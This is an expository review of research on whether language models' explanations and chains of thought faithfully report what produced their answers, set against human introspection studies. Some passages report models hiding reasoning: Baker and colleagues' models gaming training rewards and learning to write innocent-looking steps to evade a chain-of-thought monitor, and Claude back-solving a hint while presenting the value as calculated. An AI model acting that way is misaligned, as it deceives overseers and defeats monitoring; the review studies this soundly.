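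The scoring was narrow, however. Shkolnikov asked for a sentence beginning "I chose index N because", with the number filled in, so that a program could check which option the model was explaining. This reliably shows whether the explanation goes with the choice, but it gives little evidence about the reasons that came after "because", such as whether the models tended to offer the same one for every option.

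The result shows that models will give a reason for a choice even when they had none before answering, though it doesn't rule out that they sometimes do have one. Researchers therefore can't treat a sensible explanation as evidence that the reason existed when the model chose.

### Supplying a fact the model called missing

Models also give reasons for rejecting an option, often that it lacks some piece of information. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests these reasons. If a model says it ruled out a candidate because the profile doesn't give a date of death, adding one should make the model more likely to choose that candidate.

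The study used questions about people and films, with four or six candidates per question and a short profile of each candidate. After a model chose one candidate and explained what was missing from another's profile, Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile and asked the question again from scratch. For comparison, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead, and also tried both sentences on a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. The added fact didn't have to be true, because the model's explanation had cited only its absence.

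The table shows the number of cases where one edit moved the choice to the edited candidate and the other did not. The p-values are adjusted for the study's twelve comparisons.

| Comparison | Models and options | First edit only | Second edit only | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both on the rejected candidate | Three models, four options | 25 | 7 | .021 |
| | Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 | 1.000 |
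| | First three models, six options | 32 | 15 | .149 |
| Irrelevant sentence, on the rejected candidate or on an unmentioned one | First three models, four options | 19 | 9 | .349 |
| | First three models, six options | 36 | 9 | .0008 |

In the first row, adding the missing fact had the effect the stated reason implied more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference was small. In more than nine out of ten of the row's roughly 380 pairs of answers, it made no difference which sentence Rastogi added. The other two rows of this comparison showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

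In the last row, which has the lowest p-value in the study, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was in the rejected candidate's profile than when it was in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. This effect has nothing to do with the stated reason. The rejected candidate is usually the runner-up. In the six-option version, the models gave it an average probability of 14.0% before any edit, compared with 6.0% for the unmentioned candidate. A smaller push may be enough to make the runner-up the first choice, but Rastogi could test this properly in only one model, with too few cases to settle it.

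The irrelevant sentences were also rather strange, because Rastogi took them from elsewhere in the collection and changed the subject. One described a 1921 film as a season of Chilean football. The missing facts read more naturally, which may explain part of their advantage. In the third of cases where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the effect from the first row was smaller and no longer significant (p = .099, uncorrected for multiple tests).

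About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the information that the model listed as missing. These reasons sounded like things that might be wrong with a profile, but they didn't follow the words in front of the model.

In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, Rastogi's first program for reading the models' choices recorded the option a model had just rejected as its choice. If this error had not been corrected, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four. Patil's word counts have a related weakness, since they also detect that a word is present but not how the model uses it.

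### When word associations and meaning disagree

In most of these texts, a model that relied on word associations would give the same reason as one that understood the meaning. For example, the word "salmonella" is associated with biological hazards, and salmonella is itself a biological hazard. Token-driven rationales, which follow word associations rather than meaning, appear only in texts where the two conflict, such as the scenario about rightfully convicted prisoners.

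A few of the published examples happen to have this property. One of Randl's film snippets mentions signs that the film "could be a blast" and then adds, "Alas, these are only hints." Its verdict is unfavourable even though its liveliest word, "blast", is favourable. Llama 3-8B called the review negative, picked the second sentence as its reason, and changed that sentence when asked to reverse the verdict. A reader who understood the snippet would do the same, although the gloomy word "alas" may have helped the model.

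In a contrasting example from Rastogi, the question was whether the director of *The Hole*, a 1960 film, or the director of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. Llama 3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and wrote that the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*, a different film from 1921, didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and gave that sentence as its reason. By Rastogi's test, then, the stated reason did affect the choice. But the question wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall*, and a similar title and a sentence about a director's death seem to have been enough to change the model's answer.

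Two examples from small models don't show which pattern is more common. Patil's data could help answer this, because the simple classifiers rely only on word associations and must sometimes be wrong where DeepSeek-R1 is right. Patil divided the explanations by whether DeepSeek-R1 was right. Dividing them also by whether the classifier was right would identify the texts with misleading words and show how often those words appear in the model's reasons. Someone would still have to read the explanations, because a rationale can mention "a blast" while explaining why the film wasn't enjoyable.

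## Can a model's explanation report what produced its answer?

Hiding words is a good test when the explanation is a list of words, but most explanations are sentences. Researchers can test explanations written as sentences by adding a word to the question. If the answer changes, the added word helped produce the new answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced this counterfactual test in 2023. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 75 models from 13 families.

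### Adding a word to the question

In one example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. The model gave 99.8% of the probability to "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the matter, and explained that he could be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that he must be outdoors, and explained that sweeping the ground implies this. The second explanation is plausible, but it doesn't mention "greyish", the only word that had changed.

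The original version of the test measures the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also look at insertions that don't change the answer, because an informative explanation should mention those less often.

Suppose researchers make 1,000 insertions, and 50 of them change a model's answer. The table gives invented results for three styles of explanation.

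| Style | Words that changed the answer: mentioned | Words that did not: mentioned | Original score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 15 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 30% | 0.34 |
| Long | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 60% | 0.21 |
| Repeats the question | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 100% | undefined |

The last column is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it:

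$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ count the influential words that the explanations mention and omit, and $c$ and $d$ count the mentioned and omitted words that had no influence. An older form of the test uses how far the model's probabilities shift, instead of classing each word as influential or not. Companies often don't release those probabilities, and the simpler version accounted for 92% of the variation in the older score.

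The short explanations in the table get the higher correlation even though they omit 35 of the 50 words that changed the answer. The long ones mention twice as many of these words, but also 190 irrelevant ones. Irrelevant words are so common here that mentioning them lowers the correlation more than omitting influential words does. If half of the inserted words had changed the answer, and each type of explanation had still mentioned the same shares of influential and irrelevant words, the long explanations would have the higher correlation, at 0.41 compared with 0.38 for the short ones.

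Siegel and colleagues found this bias towards short explanations in real models. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, kept the 5% that read most naturally, and tested 20,000 insertions on each of three sets of common-sense questions. Most insertions had little effect. On one set, only 1.4% changed the answer of the 72-billion-weight Qwen model, and the correlation was higher for its concise explanations than for its comprehensive ones.

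They therefore ask each model for explanations of several lengths and score them together. They plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of irrelevant words mentioned, join the points and measure the area underneath. An area of 0.5 means the explanations carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 means they separate influential words from irrelevant ones perfectly. The short and long styles in the table would together score 0.72, regardless of how often insertions changed the answer.

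### Do larger models give more faithful explanations?

Within each family, larger models scored higher on this area measure. All the faithfulness scores also rose with accuracy on the original questions. The models tested ranged from 500 million to 72 billion weights, and the largest current systems are much bigger.

The improvement may come partly from the answers rather than the explanations. A weak model might change its answer because of "greyish", which no sensible explanation would mention. A stronger model is more likely to change its answer only when the new word affects the meaning, and an explanation that imitates a person's would then mention the word anyway. Siegel and colleagues make a similar point about their common-sense questions, where an accurate model's explanations can probably be both plausible and faithful. They suggest testing models on tasks where there is an incentive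 to hide how the model reached its answer.

Like Patil's word counts, the test checks only whether a word appears, so an explanation fails if it describes the word's effect without using the word itself.

Other measures support part of the trend. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and how often its rewrites of a text changed its own answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, other models predicted how the best models would behave, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The benefit grew steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models, but closed models showed no clear trend. The paper suggests that size stops mattering once a model is moderately capable.

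Lanham and colleagues had earlier found that larger models were less faithful, but they cut chains of thought short to test whether the answer depends on the written steps. Siegel and colleagues ask whether an explanation describes what influenced the answer. A larger model may need the steps less and still describe its reasons better.

### Stated weights and internal activity

A counterfactual test compares an explanation with a model's behaviour. Researchers can also compare the explanation with activity inside the network. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) did this for economic forecasts in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*. They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model with 9 billion weights, articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked whether the news in each would raise or lower one of fourteen quantities, such as employment or the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds.

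To see what drove a forecast, they used a second network that separates the model's internal activity into 131,072 features. They assigned 7,278 of these to 46 economic topics, including inflation, dividends and short selling. The contribution of feature $j$ to a forecast is

$$c_j=\sum_s z_{js}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{js}},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{p(\text{increase})}{p(\text{decrease})}$$

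where $z_{js}$ is how active the feature is at token $s$. The derivative measures how far a little more of that activity would push the forecast towards an increase. A feature therefore counts only if it is active and the forecast is sensitive to it.

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model to make the forecast and divide 100 points among the topics it considered relevant. They averaged both sets of weights over the sample and correlated them across the 46 topics. The two sets agreed substantially for some forecasts. The correlation was not statistically significant for four quantities: state and local government consumption, residential investment, the three-month Treasury bill rate and the corporate bond rate.

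The abstract calls this a "stark disconnect", which overstates the result. The partial agreement is also hard to interpret because general knowledge could account for it, as with the words that Randl's models picked. Anyone who knows some economics could guess that bond market news matters for bond rates. Averaging also hides whether the stated weights were right for a particular article. The internal measure could be wrong too, because it relies on an approximation and on the researchers' topic labels. The model also forecast under two different prompts, so it may have weighted topics differently each time.

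In one of the Treasury bill forecasts, the model gave a reason that supports the opposite prediction. When the researchers described a housing crisis, the model predicted that the rate would rise because investors would rush to buy safe assets. More demand raises the price of Treasury bills, which lowers their rate. The researchers then boosted a feature associated with quantitative easing (central banks buying bonds to stimulate the economy). The model now predicted that the rate would fall and explained that central banks cut rates in a crisis. The explanation changed along with the internal activity, but the answer changed too, so we can't tell from this example which of the two the explanation followed.

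### Reasoning steps as working notes

A chain of thought can help to produce the answer without describing how the model reached it. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain why in *State over Tokens*.

They compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The notes are essential because nothing else carries over to the next interval. But the person will write down what they need to continue rather than a record of their thinking, and may use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

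Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from all the earlier ones:

$$C_n=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}C_i\,C_{n-1-i}$$

In the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, the last number is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes out the sequence needs the first five numbers to get 42, but those numbers don't reveal the multiplications and additions. A different program could add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and work just as well.

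As Levy and colleagues note, a language model recreates its earlier internal states exactly at each step from the same tokens. The whiteboard comparison would match this only if the person had all the same thoughts again on reading the board. An accurate description is therefore still possible, as it is for post hoc explanations.

The argument shows that useful steps can be poor explanations, but experiments are needed to find out whether they are. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) brings together many such experiments. In one, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right option was always in the same position. Models then favoured that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In another, Yanda Chen and colleagues put an answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude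 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

A trace of Claude's internal activity shows how a hint can shape the steps in a written explanation. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Claude worked backwards from 4 to get an intermediate value of 0.8, which looks like the result of a calculation in the written explanation.

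Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered and correctly describes how they worked together. It doesn't have to report every internal operation. They suspect that even this is hard for current networks, which can compute an answer in several ways at once while the text presents only one. A model asked for the square root of 144 might retrieve the memorized fact that 12×12 is 144 and also calculate the root. Deleting one written step then has little effect on the answer because the other method still produces it.

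They also estimate how much research assumes that chains of thought are faithful. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the chain as an account of how the model works. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

Critics of this view reply that an incomplete chain of thought can still be informative. A monitor doesn't need a full account to detect misconduct, as long as the model sometimes writes down its plans. Baker and colleagues, whom Barez and colleagues cite, found that chains of thought could reveal models gaming their training rewards. But when the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, models learned to write innocent-looking steps and kept cheating.

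Another reply is that hard problems force a model to use its written steps. If a problem takes more computation than the network can do before producing a single token, the model has to write intermediate results into the text. The written steps are then part of the calculation, as in Dalton's addition experiment, where better steps led to better answers. They may still be incomplete or unreadable. In some tasks, models do better after writing rows of dots, so part of the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the content of the text.

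The strength of this reply also depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, developers could add training that does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) experimented on a model to collect tens of thousands of facts about its workings, then fine-tuned (further trained) models on those facts. They wanted to know whether a model has privileged access, meaning that it can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than another model can learn to explain them.

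In one set of experiments, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to the end of multiple-choice questions. The explaining model had to say whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what. In another set, the researchers copied a model's internal activity from one sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of", into its processing of another, such as "Paris is the capital of". The explaining model had to predict whether the next word would change, for example from "France" to "Italy".

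The table shows how often the whole prediction was right when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

| Explaining model | Removing a hint | Copying internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no explanation training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

From the same examples, Qwen learned to explain its own behavior better than Llama learned to explain Qwen's. Training also made a large difference. Without training, Qwen predicted a changed answer on only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed.

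The result supports privileged access, but in a fairly weak sense. Qwen can predict the answer it would give without the hint by working through the plain question. Llama has different knowledge and makes different mistakes, so it predicts Qwen's answer less accurately.

A further experiment suggests that a closely related model can describe a model's internal features as well as the model itself can. The researchers asked models to describe what individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, and another language model graded the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, a difference too small to be significant. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, rising to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' internal activity.

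These explanations also describe a slightly outdated version of the model, because the labels come from the model before its training, and the training changes it. Li and colleagues accept this because they want explanations of the original model, but it is a problem for a model that has to explain its own current answers.

### Explanations that follow a changing model

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem as a test. If training changes a model's behaviour while the labels stay the same, some of the labels become wrong. A model that has only learned to imitate the labels will repeat the outdated explanation.

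Suppose a question includes "Hint: A", and the original Qwen3-8B answers A with the hint and B without it. The label is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the model answers B either way after training, the label is no longer accurate, because removing the hint would not change the answer.

The researchers trained the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\bigl[-\log p(e\mid q)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

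The first term is small when the trained model $p$ gives a high probability to the labelled explanation $e$ for a question $q$ about its behaviour. The second measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions $x$ have moved from those of the original model $p_0$. This second term, called regularisation, limits how much the model changes, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The main experiments compared $\lambda=1$ with $\lambda=0$, which removes the term.

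The model's behaviour changed slightly despite the constraint meant to limit such changes. Where it changed, the correct explanation for the model's current behaviour differed from the one implied by the old label. The table shows how often the model's explanation matched its current behaviour in these cases.

| Task | What the explanation predicts | Fitted current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions with a hint | The answer without the hint | 79% |
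| Moral judgements of Reddit stories | The verdict without the instruction that frames the story | 82% |
| Requests from users with a stated role | Refusal or compliance without the role | 63% |

No label described the model's new behaviour, and in these cases training had, if anything, pushed the model towards the old explanation. The explanations changed when this particular model changed, so neither imitating the labels nor general knowledge of what hints usually do can produce this pattern. Without explanation training, the model's predictions on the three tasks were fully right only 14 to 18% of the time.

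The researchers tested whether the new behaviour was easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on explanations of the changed model. This copy explained the changed model correctly in 78.5% of cases, while the changed model explained itself correctly in about 88%. The copy scored no higher than the changed model did on the old labels, so the new behaviour wasn't easier to learn.

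The researchers also looked for a link between the answer and the explanation inside the network. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing it would change the answer to one question but not the other. Then they copied activity from one question to the other, one layer and token at a time. Each copy could shift the model's answer, its explanation, or both. Across these positions, the two shifts correlated at .89 in the model trained with the brake, .527 in the model trained without it, and about .20 in the original Qwen.

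Training with the brake probably taught the model to use some of the same computation for answering and explaining. A request for an explanation contains the original question, so reading the same question in both cases could produce some correlation, but this applies to all three models and can't explain why the correlation is so much higher in one of them. The evidence is less consistent for the answer the model would give without the hint, because those shifts were correlated when the researchers copied activity in one direction but not in the other.

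### Why the labels still have to fit

When the researchers removed the brake, the model's explanations instead fitted its original behaviour better than its current behaviour. During training on the hint questions, its answers agreed with the original model's only about 54% of the time, compared with about 86% when the brake was on. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model learns to base its explanations on its own behaviour only if doing so usually leads to the labelled explanation. If the labels are mostly wrong about the model, learning them directly works better.

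Researchers rewrote the labels throughout training so that a chosen share matched the model's behaviour at that moment. With at least 70% correct labels, the model's explanations followed its behaviour. At 60% or below, their accuracy collapsed. The training therefore depends on having enough examples that are true of the model, which researchers have to get by observing what it does. It does not give the model a general habit of honest self-description that holds regardless of the examples.

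The 70% figure did not hold in another experiment, in which Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models' labels agreed in only 53% of cases, yet Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour more closely than Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The experiment with rewritten labels used random errors and larger adjustments at each training step, which may be why wrong labels did more damage there.

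Larger adjustments also pose a difficulty for the proposed account. They made the model drift further from its original behaviour, which on that account should have weakened the effect, but the gap between current and outdated explanations grew. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand when the effect appears.

The skill transferred to new behaviour of a similar kind. The researchers invented nonsense questions, such as which label an imaginary cataloguing scheme gives to a "sorvian crystal", and trained the model to give particular answers. They gave it no explanations for these questions, but in 90.5% of cases it still correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answers. A model that hadn't learned the nonsense answers did no better than chance.

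These explanations are very limited. Each one follows a template stating whether the answer would change and to what, and the researchers trained and tested a separate model for each task. Such an explanation can show that a hint mattered, whereas the models in Eftekharizadeh's study almost never reported that the expert's opinion did. It doesn't include why the hint mattered or how the model weighed it against its existing knowledge, which users who ask for reasons usually want as well.

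### Making explanations and behaviour agree

Training may not need fixed labels if a program can compare a model's explanations with its behaviour. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning in *Self-CTRL*. They sampled an explanation and a behaviour separately, scored how well the explanation predicted the behaviour, and rewarded the model for a good match.

In one experiment, researchers taught a model to simulate 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The model saw sequences of flips for every coin, but it saw the chance stated as a number for only half of them. For the other half, it learned to produce realistic flips but couldn't say how biased the coins were. The researchers then rewarded it for stating a number that made its own flips likely. If the model's flips of a coin came up heads 70 times in 100, stating 0.7 earned a higher reward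 than stating 0.5.

They trained the model this way on 40 coins and set 10 aside. On those 10, the R² between the model's stated bias and its own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that had seen the true numbers for all the other coins reached 0.62. The reward therefore taught the model something about reporting its own tendencies that carried over to coins left out of this training.

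The other experiment concerned rules for refusing requests. When asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered that it wouldn't respond to them, but it did respond to one asking for an argument that non-western thinkers should be ignored. Pres and colleagues rewarded the model for stating rules that fitted its responses, with the model itself as judge. Another model given these rules then predicted refusals correctly in 92% of cases, up from 36%.

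A model can also come to match its stated rules by changing its behaviour to fit them, so a close match doesn't by itself show that the model has learned to observe itself. Pres and colleagues also tried this by rewarding responses that followed the stated rules. On HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the failure rate fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, with no substantial increase in refusals of harmless requests.

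## When do people's reports of their reasons count as evidence?

The models that Turpin and colleagues tested never mentioned that an option's position had influenced their answers, and people can make the same omission. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

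Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish. That is less likely in another of their experiments, where the influence was not embarrassing. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the average frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of these reasons may have been right, because at those rates about half of the students who gave a prompted answer would have given it anyway.

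### Reasons an observer could guess

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. For example, a stocking's knit is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its position on a table. People learn many of their theories about causes from their culture, so someone who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same reasons.

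Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Some versions said she was attractive, was academically outstanding, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each of these five factors had affected each rating. Observers who had not read a file guessed how such factors would affect their own judgements. The researchers worked out the real effects by comparing readers who had seen different versions. The table shows the correlations.

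| Quality rated | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Readers identified almost perfectly what had influenced their ratings of intelligence. But the observers were just as accurate (.98), so readers needed no special knowledge of their own thinking to do this. For the other three qualities, readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects but still resembled the observers' guesses.

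Nisbett and Wilson therefore count a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. Randl and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared the words models picked with the words people had marked.

The correlations are less reliable than they look, because each compares only five pairs of averages. The design also can't show whether any particular reader was right about what influenced her, because nobody rated the applicant both with and without the spilled coffee.

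### What people can remember of their thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that people in many of these studies could not have answered from memory. A reader who saw one version of the file has no memory of how she would have rated another. Asking people why they took more electric shock than average also invites guesses, because they can't remember what the others did.

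Their argument relies on a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time, and new items push out old ones. Some items pass into long-term memory, where the person may find them later, though often incompletely or mixed up with similar events. A person can report a thought only if it is still in one of these stores. Otherwise they have to work out what they probably did.

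Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head may attend to 45 × 7, the carried 3 and the intermediate result of 315, and can report all of these. An adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves 7 from memory and has no steps to report. With practice, people can come to retrieve answers they used to work out, which is why experts sometimes have less to say than beginners about how they do something.

| What the researcher asks for | What the answer draws on |
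|---|---|
| Thoughts spoken aloud during the task | Short-term memory |
| Everything the person remembers thinking, straight after a short task | Short-term memory and recent long-term memory |
| How the person generally did the task, after many trials | Partial memories, filled in with general knowledge |
| Why the person behaved differently from others, or what they would have done in another situation | Inference |

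Ericsson and Simon consider the first two kinds of report reliable if researchers collect them carefully. They don't expect these reports to be complete, because people tend to fall silent when a task gets hard. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a protocol (a record of someone thinking aloud) is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

In one experiment, people sorted cards and stated their rule before placing each one. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. But stating a rule may commit a person to following it, so the result is weaker evidence about rules that people follow in silence.

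The two sides also disagree about a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at the same time. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had helped. Nisbett and Wilson doubt even those reports, because people who had first seen a useless hint all credited that hint instead. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the swinging cord. Those who didn't mention it said the solution came all at once, and in such cases the model predicts that people won't remember any intermediate step.

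Thinking aloud could also change the thinking it is supposed to reveal. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), using a game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud and 60 to play as usual. Those who spoke took longer (125 seconds against 118) and solved slightly fewer problems (49% against 53%, a difference not quite significant), but the same problems were hard for both groups. This suggests that speaking slows people down without changing how they reason, though it doesn't show that what they say is accurate. The researchers also discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the game.

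### Explaining a choice they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to check individuals' reports. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. In a follow-up, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) describe the method as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. Wu's false claims about which response a model had preferred are a written version of the card trick.

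People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even counting those who said afterwards they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. The researchers call this choice blindness. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the wrong face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman with a solemn face, so their answers still contained some trace of the real choice.

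How often people notice a swap depends on the material and on when researchers ask. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people noticed 34% of swaps with neutral faces but 18% with sad ones. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents spoke up immediately, while 55 to 58% said afterwards that they had noticed.

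People may notice swaps and keep quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the idea more directly. In their experiment, 64 people chose between pictures on a computer, and eight times in each session the screen showed the rejected picture as if the person had chosen it. The researchers later explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants correctly identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not mentioned (65.5%). Their pupils had also widened when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not they said anything.

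That 65.5% combines two different results. With colour photographs, people identified 115 of 138 unmentioned swaps (83%). With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the 2005 experiment, they identified only 20 of 68 (29%). Some of those were probably lucky guesses, since people also picked out about 9% of the pairs that hadn't been swapped. Many people probably missed the swapped faces or quickly forgot them. In the face experiment, people's pupils widened even for swaps they neither mentioned nor identified later. This suggests that their brains registered a mismatch, though they may not have been aware of it.

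Ten people said nothing about the swaps during the photograph experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the study, and eight said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. They noticed more than the original account implies, but their reasons were no better as evidence of why they had made their choices.

Human reports also draw on signals about the body's own movements. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they reached it through the wrong action. The signal about the action influenced what they said, although it led them to the wrong conclusion. People's reports therefore depend on memories and internal signals as well as guesses based on shared theories, but those memories and signals can be weak, go unmentioned or mislead.

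### A causal link between state and report

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. This standard doesn't depend on consciousness or require the model to observe its own workings directly. The model can learn about itself as it would learn about someone else, for instance by reading what it has written.

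Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the standard with two cases. In the first, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. Parts of the description might loosely fit what happened. For example, the rhymes in the first lines did influence the later ones, because the model generates each word based on the text so far. But Comșa and Shanahan think imitation of human writers is by far the most plausible explanation, so they don't count the description as introspection.

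The second case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model can't look up this setting, and its training data can't contain the value for the current conversation. But the setting affects the text the model writes, and the model reads that text. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro estimated that its temperature was relatively low, citing its consistent and focused responses. Comșa and Shanahan regard a correct inference of this kind as a minimal example of introspection.

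A single correct answer is weak evidence that the temperature setting caused the model's answer, since a model that always answered "low" would be right whenever the setting was low. When the researchers asked the same question at a high temperature, the model gave a rambling reply and denied having such a setting. To establish a causal link, they would need to show that the answers change with the setting over many trials.

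Even a reliable estimate would fail Nisbett and Wilson's test, because anyone who read the same text could make the same inference. That test is the more useful of the two for a researcher who wants to use reports as data, because a report that any reader could have written adds nothing to the text it describes.

A causal link without accuracy isn't enough either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method in which one network describes a model's internal activity in English and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction succeeds, the description must contain information about the activity, but it may still be wrong about what the activity does. For example, the first network might describe the model as believing it is in a test when the activity only reflects how artificial the prompt looks.

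### Which conditions can a model meet?

The results of Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that people who think aloud mostly voice thoughts they would have had anyway. A model's chain of thought is closer to the whiteboard notes that Levy and colleagues describe, because later steps depend on what is already written. Models may therefore not meet Ericsson and Simon's main condition, even though they write the chain of thought while working on an answer.

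Duncker's rule is also less safe for models, because a chain of thought can be misleading in what it includes, not just incomplete because it leaves out a hint. Claude worked out the 0.8 backwards from a hint, but the number looked like the result of a calculation.

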